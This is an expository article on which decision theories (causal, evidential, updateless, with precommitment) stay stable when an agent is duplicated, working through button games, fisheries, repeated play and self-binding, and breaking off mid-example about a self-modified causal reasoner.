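# Which decision theories stay stable when an agent is duplicated: causal decision theory, updateless decision theory and precommitment

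## What is the claim about stability and duplication?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. Its textbook problems assume that a single agent both makes a plan and carries it out. Duplication breaks this assumption by producing a second agent with the same memories, values and reasoning as the first, so that one agent makes the plan and two carry it out. In October 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that only some combinations of decision theory and values are stable under duplication. An agent with an unstable combination would want its copies to have a different one.

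Suppose a machine will copy a person tonight. Tomorrow two people will wake in separate rooms, each with the memories and character of the person who fell asleep, and each will find two buttons. One button gives one unit of pleasure to whoever presses it, and the other gives two units to the person in the other room. Each person presses one button without knowing which one the other person presses. The table lists the units for the copy in room 1 first, then those for the copy in room 2.

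| | Room 2 gives | Room 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Room 1 gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Room 1 takes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both copies descend from the person who falls asleep, so she has a future in both rooms. If she cares about her own future and adds its two parts together, she hopes both copies will give, because that yields four units in total, compared with two if both take. In the morning each copy also cares about its own future, but that future is now in one room, where taking adds a unit whatever the other copy does. The numbers come from Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who described a version in which only one copy chooses in the discussion below his essay *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). Dai argued that an egoist would prefer beforehand that the copy give but would take once it was that copy, and so has a reason to turn itself into another kind of agent before the copying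 starts.

### Three decision theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses. An agent who thinks the closed box has a 1 per cent chance of being full expects $10,000 from taking it alone and $11,000 from taking both. Taking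 both is worth $1,000 more at every other probability too, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. The act counts as evidence about the world as well as a cause of changes in it. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an agent who takes only the closed box should expect $990,000 and one who takes both should expect $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes only the closed box. With *U* for utility, *a* for the act and *o* for what the agent has observed, EDT maximises E(*U* | *a*, *o*) and CDT maximises E(*U* | do(*a*), *o*). Here "do" means that the agent treats its act as an intervention from outside and ignores whatever normally causes such acts.

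Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule that an agent should follow the policy that looks best given its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. A policy is a map from observations to acts. In symbols, the agent picks the policy *f* that maximises E(*U* | *f*), which is not conditioned on the observation *o*. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) illustrates this with a threat. Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so under CDT she doesn't retaliate. Under UDT she compares policies. If Bob rarely steals from people who retaliate, a policy of retaliation seldom harms her, so she follows it even when he does steal and retaliating leaves her worse off.

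Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where he wrote it for a computer program that knows its own source code and chooses its output by considering every place in the world where that code runs. A duplicated agent is the obvious case of code that runs in several places, and Dai had already posed a puzzle about duplication on the Extropians mailing list in September 1997. In the puzzle, an experimenter duplicates a sleeper if a coin lands heads and leaves the sleeper single if it lands tails. Dai saw two defensible answers, 1/2 and 2/3, for the probability that someone who wakes up should give to heads, and Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, argued for 1/2. In the same thread, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that when the copies bet money, the answer also depends on their values, since a clone may or may not value money that goes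 to another clone as much as its own. Dai (2002) later added that two copies of one person need game theory even when their preferences are identical, because they are two people whose decisions interact.

Dai says in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) and the discussion below it that decisions by minds that can copy themselves were among the problems that led him to updateless decision theory. A comment below his essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) gives anthropic reasoning (reasoning about which of several possible observers one is) as his original reason for considering an updateless approach.

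### What "selfish" means when there are two of you

Each of these theories takes a utility function as given, and the trouble in the two rooms depends as much on that function as on the theory. An indexical value, such as "my welfare" or "soon", refers to something different depending on who holds it or when. Two people who each want to be the richest person in town have the same value but cannot both be satisfied, whereas two people who both want peace want the same outcome. One commenter below Dai's 2011 essay compared an indexical value to a file address in a computer's memory, which leads to different data when it is copied to a computer with other files.

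A forward-selfish utility function is indexical in this way, and it values only the agent's own future selves. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the welfare of the copies in rooms 1 and 2, the ancestor's forward-selfish utility is *w*₁ + *w*₂, because both copies are her future selves. The utility is *w*₁ for the copy in room 1 and *w*₂ for the copy in room 2. The utility function stays the same overnight, but "my own future selves" refers to two people in the evening and one in the morning.

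A copy-symmetric utility function weights every copy's welfare equally, whichever copy has that function. The ancestor and both of her successors have the utility function *w*₁ + *w*₂, so they rank the four cells of the table the same way.

Ordinary selfishness does not determine which of these utility functions a person has, which is the main point of Armstrong's 2014 post. "I care about what happens to me later" fully describes someone's values only if they will have just one later self. Once there might be several, the description is incomplete, because more than one utility function agrees with it in every ordinary case. Even the forward-selfish ancestor's concern for both copies is only one possibility. Some philosophers hold a non-branching view of personal identity, on which a person with exactly one successor survives and a person with two does not. An ancestor whose values followed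 this view would not care what happened to the copy in either room, so the conflict between them would not matter to her.

Dai considered three ways to build a selfish agent. In the first, the agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. In the second, it depends on the state of the world and uses a detailed description of the agent that is fixed at the start. In the third, the agent starts by counting everybody and, at each observation, drops anyone who has not made the same one. An agent of the third design would come into conflict with its copy almost at once, since each stops counting the other as soon as they see different rooms. Dai thought that only the second design gives a reflectively consistent agent, one that has no wish to rewrite itself.

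### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's argument takes up two short paragraphs near the end of his post and includes no numbers or proof. He introduced it as a way to compare the quality of value systems by their own criteria. One example he gave of an inferior system is that of agents who use CDT and value all future versions of themselves but no other copies.

He reasoned that, before the duplication, such an agent wants its duplicates to cooperate and to value each other equally, because that gives its current self the highest expected utility. But if each duplicate has the agent's original utility function, he wrote, "CDT guarantees rivalry", which would probably harm them all. For the sake of its current overall values, the agent therefore wants its future selves to have different indexical values from its own.

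The word "probably" matters because the argument works only when competition destroys something or when help is worth more to the copy that gets it than to the copy that gives it. In the two rooms, rivalry leaves each copy with one unit when both could have had two. If the copies merely split a fixed sum without waste, an ancestor who adds *w*₁ and *w*₂ gets the same total however they split it, so she has no reason to interfere. Cases that meet the condition are common enough, but Armstrong did not state it.

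He then named three ways to avoid the problem. The first replaces CDT with UDT, so that the copies follow the policy that looked best before the split. The second keeps CDT and adds precommitment, an act that fixes an agent's later choices, or those of its later copies, in advance. The third keeps the decision theory unchanged and makes the utility function copy-symmetric. Replying to a commenter, Armstrong connected the three by explaining that UDT, or CDT with precommitments, makes selfish agents who do not know which copy they are behave just as agents who value every copy would. The post itself does not mention the condition that agents don't know which copy they are, and this condition may not hold for long, because a copy can often find out which room it is in.

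He also wrote that a selfish utility function is stable if it has an exponential discount rate, which shrinks the weight of a benefit by the same proportion for each further unit of delay, and that no other discount rate is stable. The remark makes sense as a parallel case, in which the parties who may disagree are the same person today and next year, and "soon" is the indexical whose reference shifts. It cannot be a fourth repair for the two rooms, because a copy that discounts its own future exponentially and follows CDT still takes the unit for itself.

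Armstrong also concluded that many utility functions without indexicals are stable when an agent can modify itself, while most selfish and indexical ones are not.

### Two kinds of stability

Armstrong called his three repairs more "evolutionarily stable" (the quotation marks are his), but an agent could check the property he described by reasoning alone. A decision theory and utility function are self-endorsing if an agent who holds them would not, judging by that same theory and utility, want to change them in its future selves. Dai had the same test in mind in 2011 when he wrote that an AI would judge its decision theory by that theory and modify itself if the theory fell short. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies a recent formal relative, "tiling", for several versions of UDT. Agents tile if their successors keep their features.

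In biology the phrase has an exact and quite different meaning. John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in 1972, in an essay on the evolution of fighting, and a paper that he and George Price published in 1973, on why animals of one species so seldom fight to the death, made it widely known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith gave Price the credit for the idea. An ESS is a strategy that, once common in a population, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative under natural selection. Write *W*(*J*, *I*) for the payoff to an individual who plays *J* against one who plays *I*. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), *I* is an ESS if, for every other strategy *J*, one of two conditions holds:

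- *W*(*I*, *I*) > *W*(*J*, *I*). Against the common type, the common type does better than the newcomer.
- *W*(*I*, *I*) = *W*(*J*, *I*) and *W*(*I*, *J*) > *W*(*J*, *J*). The two do equally well against the common type, and the common type does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself.

The second condition covers newcomers who lose nothing while they are rare. Suppose a game pays each player 2 if both play *S* and 1 otherwise. In a population that never plays *S*, the existing strategy fails the first condition because a single *S*-player does as well as everyone else. It also fails the second, because when two *S*-players meet they earn 2 each, and their type spreads.

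The payoffs are contributions to reproductive success. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) thought this was the main justification for applying game theory to animals, since injury, food and territory can all be measured by their effect on fitness, whereas human desires have no such common measure. An outcome can be stable without any animal approving of it. In his model of a contest won by the animal prepared to display for longer, the animals at the ESS gain nothing on average, because the fitness they lose by displaying cancels out what they gain from the prize. He remarked that rational players would toss a coin instead.

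The two buttons show how far apart the tests can be. Imagine a large population whose members meet at random, play the game once and leave offspring in proportion to their units. Taking is an ESS: against a taker, another taker gets 1 and a giver gets 0, so the first condition holds. Giving is not, because a taker among givers gets 3 where they get 2. Natural selection would therefore keep a population of takers as it is. The forward-selfish ancestor, on the night before the copying, would pay to turn both of her successors into givers. Taking passes the biological test and fails hers. (Much hangs on the random meetings, which duplicates of one ancestor may well not have.)

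Armstrong himself gave a counterexample. He imagined a person who regards her future selves as strangers and cares nothing about them. She would not eat, save money or step out of the road for their sake, so she would soon die, and selection would quickly remove agents like her. Yet she has no wish to change her future selves, because nothing that happens to them matters to her. Armstrong called this the most ridiculous selfish utility function of all and conceded that his argument did not apply to it.

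## Why do duplicates of a selfish causal reasoner become rivals?

A copy that presses the giving button gives up the 1 unit it could have taken, and the other copy gets 2. With these payoffs, the copies become rivals because their values narrow at the split from two future people to one, and because each follows causal decision theory and so treats the other's act as fixed. The easiest case to start with is one in which only the narrowing matters.

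### Only one copy has the buttons

In Dai's version, from the discussion below *Where do selfish values come from?*, only one copy chooses between taking 1 unit for itself and giving 2 units to the other. Suppose the ancestor thinks she is equally likely to become either copy, and considers two rules for whichever copy chooses.

- If the rule is to give, she has an even chance of being the chooser, who gets 0, and of being the other copy, who gets 2. She expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.
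- If the rule is to take, the chooser gets 1 and the other copy gets 0. She expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

She prefers the rule of giving. An ancestor who adds up the welfare of her two successors gets doubled numbers, 2 against 1, but the same ranking. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the idea of a chance of becoming one copy rather than the other makes sense.

In the morning the chooser compares 0 with 1 and takes the unit. Its arithmetic is correct. It knows everything the ancestor knew, and also that it is the copy with the buttons. Its forward-selfish utility function puts no weight on the 2 units that the other copy could have had. If the chooser gives up *c* by giving and the other copy gains *b*, the ancestor prefers giving whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but the chooser prefers taking whenever *c* is greater than 0. They therefore disagree whenever *c* is greater than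 0 but less than *b*.

Causal decision theory does not cause the rivalry here. The other copy does nothing, so the chooser has no action by that copy to treat as fixed. A chooser who followed evidential decision theory would also take, since it expects 0 conditional on giving and 1 conditional on taking.

### Both copies have the buttons

The game with buttons in both rooms is a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Let *p* be the probability, in one copy's estimate, that the other copy gives and so brings it 2 units. A follower of CDT calculates:

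- expected utility of giving = 2*p*
- expected utility of taking = 1 + 2*p*

Taking has an expected payoff 1 unit higher than giving for every value of *p*. A copy that is 99 per cent sure the other will give expects 1.98 from giving and 2.98 from taking. If it is 99 per cent sure the other will take, it expects 0.02 from giving and 1.02 from taking. Each copy can therefore decide to take without predicting what the other will do, and each ends up with 1.

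The argument depends on using the same *p* in both lines. The copies' acts have a common cause, the character and memories that both inherited from the ancestor, so a causal diagram would have arrows from that shared history to each act. When a CDT agent imagines intervening on its own act, it deletes the arrow leading into that act. The arrow leading to the other copy's act remains, but nothing now connects the two acts, so the probability that the other copy gives is the same whichever button the agent imagines pressing. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that a more accurate diagram would not help. Even if a CDT agent draws in the decision procedure that it shares with its twin, its imagined intervention cuts the link, so it cannot use the fact that it faces a duplicate, however certain it is of that fact.

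Under EDT, the probability that the other copy gives can differ according to whether this one gives or takes. Let *g* be that probability if this copy gives, and *t* if it takes. The expected utilities are then 2*g* for giving and 1 + 2*t* for taking, so an EDT agent gives if *g* − *t* is more than ½. For perfect copies in identical rooms, *g* is 1 and *t* is 0, so giving yields 2 and taking yields 1. A CDT agent in effect always treats *g* and *t* as equal.

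The copies don't have to be perfect for a follower of EDT to give. If the probability that they press the same button is the same for either button, the follower gives once it passes 75 per cent. But EDT needs that probability as an input. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) draws a similar diagram for ordinary players, whose common causes might include learning decision theory at college or hearing the same briefing before the game. It concludes that EDT yields no decision without explicit probabilities for those causes. Duplicates are an easier case because they share their whole history up to the split, although they begin to diverge as soon as they wake in different rooms.

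How closely twins must match before a follower of EDT cooperates also depends on the stakes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes psychological twins who receive $1 million each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating costs $1,000 and brings the other twin $1 million, so a follower of EDT cooperates if the twins match more than 50.05 per cent of the time. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) uses prison terms instead. Twinky and her clone, neither of whom cares about the other, serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. If every year in prison is equally bad, EDT favours silence when the clones match more than about 71 per cent of the time. Some of the intuitive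 appeal of cooperating with a twin may therefore come from examples in which the recipient gains a thousand times what the giver loses.

### Is taking a mistake?

Many decision theorists think that a CDT agent is right to take. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) lists Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce among those who consider it rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself in a single round, because defecting gives a better outcome whatever the opponent does. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2021) states the general principle behind such arguments, which is that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would leave one better off. A copy that chooses to give violates this principle, since it knows it would have got 1 unit more by taking.

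Schwarz is discussing a challenge from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports a version for sequences of choices. Suppose one person visited both rooms in turn, made both choices and kept all the units. Taking twice would earn her 2 units and giving twice would earn her 4, so under the sequence version she should give twice. After the split, however, nobody makes both choices or receives both payoffs. A defender of CDT can therefore accept the principle for one person's sequence of choices and deny that it applies to two people with separate interests.

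The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks taking is plainly wrong when the copies are exact. In *Can you control the past?* (2021) he imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone copies it, moves the copy far away and gives both systems identical inputs. Each can send the other $1 million or take $1,000. Whatever one system writes on the whiteboard in its room will also appear on the other's whiteboard. Carlsmith infers that the two cannot choose differently, so a CDT agent compares its options using payoffs it should not expect. In the two rooms, the copy that expects 2.98 from taking will get 1.

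A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that the argument proves too much. If both systems are deterministic and have already defected, then "if you had cooperated, your twin would have cooperated" and "if you had cooperated, your twin would still have defected" both start from an impossibility, so logic alone allows both conclusions. The dispute is therefore about which impossible or merely hypothetical situations a chooser should compare, and it can't be resolved by looking at the payoffs.

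The rivalry doesn't depend on whether CDT's defenders or its critics are right. Both sides agree that two forward-selfish agents who follow CDT will take and get 1 each, and that they would have got 2 each if both had given. That is enough to make the ancestor dissatisfied with her successors. Soares and Fallenstein, who think defection is a mistake, say the right advice changes at the moment of copying. If a programmer can alter one agent's code after the copying but before it acts, CDT correctly recommends reprogramming it to defect. But they argue that the agent should not follow CDT if the programmer is writing the code that both copies will run.

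### Changing one ingredient at a time

The table shows what happens when the copies change either their decision theory or their values. Each entry lists a copy's choice, then its expected utility from giving and from taking. EDT's entries assume perfect correlation, and *p* is again the probability that the other copy gives.

| Decision theory and values | One copy chooses | Both copies choose |
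|---|---|---|
| CDT, forward-selfish | takes (0 against 1) | takes (2*p* against 1 + 2*p*) |
| EDT, forward-selfish | takes (0 against 1) | gives (2 against 1) |
| CDT, copy-symmetric | gives (2 against 1) | gives (3 + *p* against 2 + *p*) |
| EDT, copy-symmetric | gives (2 against 1) | gives (4 against 2) |

When both copies choose, they take only if they have forward-selfish values and follow CDT. If they follow EDT instead, they give because each treats its own giving as evidence that the other will give. Copies with copy-symmetric utility give because each gift adds 1 to the total, whether or not the other reciprocates.

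When only one copy chooses, the recipient has no act that could be correlated with the chooser's, so giving is no evidence that the chooser will get anything in return. Of the two changes in the table, only the change of values makes this copy give. (Updateless decision theory treats this case differently from EDT because it evaluates the rule from before the split.) Armstrong's remark that CDT "guarantees rivalry" therefore needs a qualification. Forward-selfish values can defeat the ancestor's wishes even if the copies don't use CDT, and CDT cannot defeat those wishes if the copies value each other equally.

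In the one-sided case, EDT does help if the copies choose before they learn whose choice will count. Suppose both press a button and a coin then decides whose press takes effect. A follower of EDT expects the other copy to press the same button, so it has an even chance of receiving 2 if it presses "give" and an even chance of receiving 1 if it presses "take". Its expected utility is 1 for giving and 0.5 for taking, so it gives, as the ancestor wanted. Once a copy learns that it is the chooser, it knows it won't be the recipient and would rather take.

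A selfish CDT agent chooses to take even before the coin falls, because its own press matters only if the coin picks it, and in that case taking brings it 1 and giving brings it 0. So uncertainty about which copy it is doesn't make it generous. Carlsmith makes a similar point against an attempt to get CDT agents to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor might work by simulating the agent, so an agent facing the boxes might itself be the simulation, in which case leaving the open box would cause the predictor to put the million in the closed one. This gives a CDT agent a reason to leave the open box only if the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. If each cares only about itself, the simulation, which is about to end, gains nothing from either choice, and the real agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. A selfish agent that doesn't know which one it is will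 therefore take both boxes. In this defence of CDT, as in the table, the result depends on the shared goal.

### More than two copies

Now suppose there are *n* copies, and each gift of 2 units is split equally among the other *n* − 1. If everyone gives, each copy has 2 units, and if everyone takes, each has 1. A copy that takes still gains 1 unit whatever the others do, so CDT agents with forward-selfish values all take. The harm one taker does to each other copy shrinks as the group grows, and is only 0.02 units among 101 copies. But each copy is then harmed by 100 takers, and the ancestor's total loss rises from 2 units with two copies to 101 with 101.

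In that game the loss per copy is always 1. When the copies share a resource they can exhaust, the outcome gets worse as their number grows. Suppose they draw on a common stock, such as a fishery, and each unit of effort yields less as total effort rises. If a copy's effort is *x* and the total effort is *X*, the copy gets *x*(1 − *X*). Together the copies get *X*(1 − *X*), which reaches its maximum of ¼ when *X* is ½. An ancestor who adds up her successors' welfare wants their total effort to stop at ½.

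A forward-selfish follower of CDT takes the others' total effort, *Y*, as fixed and maximises *x*(1 − *Y* − *x*) by choosing *x* = (1 − *Y*)/2. If all the copies expect each other to choose as they do, each must put in 1/(*n* + 1). Their total effort is then *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows, and at 1 the stock yields nothing. The table gives the share of the best possible total that they receive, which is 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

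| Number of copies | Share of the best total that they receive |
|---|---|
| 2 | 89% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 4% |

Two copies waste about a ninth of what they could have had, and a hundred copies waste nearly all of it. As with the buttons, changing either the decision theory or the values removes the loss. A follower of EDT who expects the other copies to match its effort exactly maximises *x*(1 − *nx*), which gives *x* = 1/(2*n*) and a total effort of ½. A follower of CDT with copy-symmetric utility maximises *X*(1 − *X*) and also reaches a total of ½. The duplicates' values and decision theory therefore matter much more to an agent that expects to have many duplicates than to one that expects to have a single twin.

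### Did the copy's values change?

So far, "the values narrow at the split" has been a neutral description. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a stronger claim in 2022, arguing that the agent's preferences change between the copying and the choice.

Christiano imagined that someone duplicates him at 7 a.m. and takes the copies to two cities. A bell will ring at 8 a.m. in one of the cities. Until then, each copy is indifferent about whether the copy in the city with the bell or the one in the silent city should stub his toe. As soon as the bell rings, the copy who hears it strongly prefers that the other stub his toe. One might object that each copy cared about himself all along and has merely found out which one he is. Christiano responded that before the copying there was one person, who knew that he would have two successors and cared about both. At some point between then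 and the bell, Christiano wrote, he has become "much more parochial".

The narrowing happens in two steps, so some of the conflict begins at the split and the rest begins when each copy learns where he is. Suppose a copy is offered a deal before the bell, when he doesn't know which city he is in. If he himself would lose 1 unit and the other copy would gain 2, a forward-selfish follower of CDT refuses, since he knows that he will lose wherever he is. If instead the copy in the city with the bell would lose 1 and the copy in the silent city would gain 2, he expects ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5 and accepts, as the ancestor would. After the bell, the copy who heard it objects to this second deal, because he now knows that he is the one who loses.

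One can reply to Christiano that the ancestor and each copy hold the same indexical value, "my welfare", and that only the referent of "my" has changed. Christiano anticipated this reply and thought the disagreement was semantic. He wrote that either his preferences change, or they stay fixed but rely on a concept such as "the real me" whose meaning changes, and that the two descriptions are equivalent.

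He is right as far as predicting what the copies do. Under either description, the ancestor ranks the outcome in which both give above every other, and each copy ranks the outcome in which it alone takes above that one. But the two descriptions suggest different remedies. If the problem were that the utility function changed, an ancestor could hope to prevent it by making sure that each copy inherits hers exactly. If the reply is right, exact inheritance causes the rivalry, and she needs, as Armstrong argued, successors with a different function, one that names both of them and still refers to both after they wake.

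Neither description shows that the copy is irrational. Christiano compared his situation to a creature whose goals change every midnight. On Monday it wants to create beauty and would like to stop the change, but on Tuesday it wants to create joy and has no special reason to return to Monday's project. A copy that takes is like the creature on Tuesday. The ancestor can regret the copy's choice in advance, but her regret gives the copy no reason, by its own values, to choose differently.

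### When the copies have no reason to compete

The copies may still agree on everything that matters to them. In Christiano's example, someone who wants money to improve the world would still pay $1 to give his counterpart $2 after the split, because the counterpart can spend it just as well. The narrowing of concern affects only what a person wants for himself, such as an unhurt toe, so duplicates of an altruist could cooperate over money and still compete over comfort.

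Even entirely forward-selfish copies who follow CDT can cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose both have buttons in every round, each round has probability *d* of being followed by another, and each copy gives until the other takes, then takes in every later round. A copy that keeps giving expects a total of 2/(1 − *d*). A copy that takes now gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, so it expects a total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Giving is at least as good if *d* is ½ or more. A CDT agent can act on this calculation because giving in this round helps cause the other copy to give in the next.

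Repetition can also sustain the one-sided gift if the roles change. If a coin toss picks the chooser in each round, a copy expects 1 unit per future round while both follow the rule of giving, and 0.5 once they stop. The chooser gives up 1 unit now to keep the extra 0.5 per future round, which is worthwhile if *d* is at least 2/3. If the same copy is the chooser every time, it gains nothing from the other's goodwill and takes in every round. Cooperation between strict followers of CDT who know each other to be such can also break down if the last round is fixed. Neither has a reason to give in the last round, so neither has a future reward to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Even when the end is open, two copies that each expect the other to take will both keep taking.

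An enforceable contract works even if the copies never meet again. If an outside authority imposes a fine of more than 1 unit on any copy that takes, CDT favors giving whatever the other copy does. Both copies would sign such a contract before pressing the buttons, because it raises each one's payoff from 1 to 2. In the one-sided case, the chooser would sign only if the recipient could pay for the gift. A payment of 1.5 units would leave each of them half a unit better off than if the chooser simply took. But pleasure can't be transferred like money, and a recipient with nothing to offer can't buy the gift. Only the ancestor would arrange the gift without payment, and she has to do so before the copying.

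## Would the agent bind itself before it is copied?

The ancestor and her successors all follow causal decision theory, but it has different implications for her on the evening before the copying. Each copy controls only its own button, but anything the ancestor does that evening to settle which buttons her successors press causes both their acts, so she can count the effects of both.

### What binding is worth

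Suppose an engineer offers to disconnect the taking button in each room, and the ancestor would pay by giving up *k* units of pleasure later that evening. If she declines, she expects both copies to take. For an ancestor who adds up the welfare of her successors, the comparison is:

- expected utility of binding = 4 − *k*
- expected utility of not binding = 2

She should accept if *k* is less than 2. If she instead treats the copying as an even chance of waking in either room, she expects 2 units if both copies give and 1 if both take, so she should pay at most 1. If the copies pay in the morning, both ways of counting give a limit of 1 unit per copy. If only one copy has buttons, the limits for paying tonight fall to 1 unit and ½ a unit, respectively.

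Each gift adds 1 to the copies' total welfare, so an ancestor who values that total would pay up to 1 unit even if the engineer could reach only one room. The copy in that room would end up with nothing and the other with 3, but her willingness to pay doesn't depend on the copies treating each other fairly or giving in return.

The value of binding also depends on what she expects unbound copies to do. If each would take with probability *r*, binding both is worth 2*r*. Perfect twins who follow evidential decision theory (EDT) give without being bound when both have buttons, so *r* is 0 and binding them is worth nothing. When only one twin has buttons, that twin takes, and binding it is again worth 1 unit to an ancestor who adds up the twins' welfare. Followers of EDT can therefore have reason to bind their successors too.

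The most an agent would give up to bind its future copies rises with the number of copies. In the fishery, ten unbound copies receive a third of the best possible total, so their ancestor would give up as much as two-thirds of that total to hold their combined effort at ½.

### Locks, resolutions and rewritten values

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) lists several ways to commit a future self. An agent can leave money in escrow, make a public commitment or have itself tied to the mast. If it has access to its own motives or decision algorithm, it can rewire them. It can also decide to be a consistent person and make the effort. All of these might bind an agent whose values stay the same, but some of them fail when the successors are forward-selfish.

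An outside mechanism removes or penalizes an option without changing the copy's values or reasoning. The disconnected button is one example. Another is an escrow, in which the ancestor leaves a deposit for each copy with a third party. Each deposit is worth more than 1 unit to its copy, which gets it back only if it gives. A copy that follows CDT will then give, regardless of what it expects the other to do. Both copies get their deposits back, so the only cost is the third party's fee.

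Such a mechanism is weak because each copy still wants to take and will give up as much as 1 unit to get round it. If a copy can reconnect the button by giving up 0.3 units, both copies will do so, both will take, and each will end up with 0.7 units, which is worse than if the ancestor had done nothing. The mechanism is useful only if a copy would have to give up more than 1 unit to get round it.

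A resolution doesn't change the buttons, the payoffs or the copy's reasoning. The ancestor falls asleep resolved to give, and each copy wakes up remembering this, but taking is still worth 1 unit more to it than giving. Unless breaking a resolution is unpleasant enough to outweigh that unit, the copy takes. The ancestor can foresee this, so she shouldn't rely on a resolution alone.

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz discusses how, under some forms of CDT, an ideally rational agent cannot always carry out a plan that it was rational to choose, even if its basic desires are stable and it learns nothing relevant between one choice and the next. A forward-selfish copy is less likely still to carry out its ancestor's plan, because it no longer ranks the outcomes as the ancestor did.

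Anthony DiGiovanni denies that a later self does anything wrong by ignoring an earlier self's plan. He defends time-slice rationality, the view that an agent at each moment is responsible only for the act it is choosing then. Suppose the two selves share the same values, and their acts together are certain to turn out worse by those values than some other sequence. On this view, the later self still has no rational duty to avoid the loss, because it is choosing only one act. If this is right for selves who share their values, the copies owe even less to an ancestor whose values they don't share.

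Armstrong's own principle also excludes forward-selfish copies. It says that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later copy forgets the commitment or has different preferences, and he adds in a footnote that identical selfish copies do have different preferences. To settle what selfish copies should do, he needs a further principle, which lets copies who are bound to decide alike ignore the outcomes in which they differ. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object, and suggests thinking of the principle as a deal that every selfish agent would want everyone to follow. But wanting everyone to keep a deal doesn't cause anyone to keep it, so a copy that follows CDT is free to take.

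Rewriting changes whatever would have made the copy break its resolution. The ancestor can give her successors copy-symmetric utility or replace their decision rule. A copy with copy-symmetric utility won't sacrifice anything to escape, because by its own values it gains 1 unit by giving. A new decision rule must be chosen more carefully, because forward-selfish followers of EDT still take when only one of them has buttons. Rewriting also covers occasions the ancestor has not foreseen, whereas the engineer can disconnect only the buttons he knows about.

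In his 2014 post, Armstrong listed CDT with precommitment and updateless decision theory as separate repairs. They are clearly separate if the precommitment only restricts the copies' actions, because the copies still reason causally. If the precommitment replaces the copies' decision rule, they no longer follow CDT, and precommitment becomes a way for a CDT agent to reach something close to updateless decision theory.

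### Why the timing matters

The engineer's offer is worth accepting in the evening but worth refusing in the morning. The table shows the gain from a free binding when both copies have buttons and would otherwise take. The ancestor's gain is the sum of both copies' gains.

| When the agent binds | What the binding causes | Gain to whoever binds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | Both copies give | 2 |
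| After the copying, alone | One copy gives | −1 |
| After the copying, by a contract that needs both signatures | Both copies give | 1 |

The second row shows why *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* says that someone who can reprogram an agent between the copying and the choice should make it defect. The reprogramming changes only that agent's act, and the agent loses 1 unit by giving.

Soares and Fallenstein's paper also describes a blackmail case to which the same reasoning applies. A researcher obtains the source code of an AI system that trades shares, and can predict perfectly what it will do. He has a virus that, once released, will cost them both at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a system that follows CDT would rather pay $100 million than lose at least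 $150 million, so the researcher releases it.

If the system can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, CDT recommends becoming a system that refuses to pay, because this causes him to keep the virus to himself. If he already has the old code and bases his prediction on it, rewriting cannot change the prediction. A refusal would only raise the loss from $100 million to $150 million, so CDT recommends remaining a system that pays.

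An agent that may be copied without warning therefore has reason to bind itself early. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone will copy the ancestor overnight and put the copies in the two rooms. Unbound copies lose 2 units between them, so she loses 0.02 units in expectation for each day she delays binding.

### What a self-modified CDT agent becomes

An agent that follows CDT and can rewrite itself freely will adopt whichever rule has the best causal consequences from that moment on. In discussions of decision theory, the resulting rule is called "son of CDT". An example with three copies shows that it is neither CDT nor UDT.

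On Monday a machine copies a woman, and one of the two copies moves to another city. On Tuesday the copy who stayed home learns that the machine will copy her again on Wednesday, so she rewrites herself to make her successors give to each other. On Wednesday the two new copies give to each other in the two rooms, and each gets 2 units.

Suppose one of the twins has to play against the copy who moved away. On Tuesday, the woman at home had to decide what her successors should do in such a game. The traveller had already left, and nothing the woman at home did could change what the traveller would do, so she chose the rule of taking.

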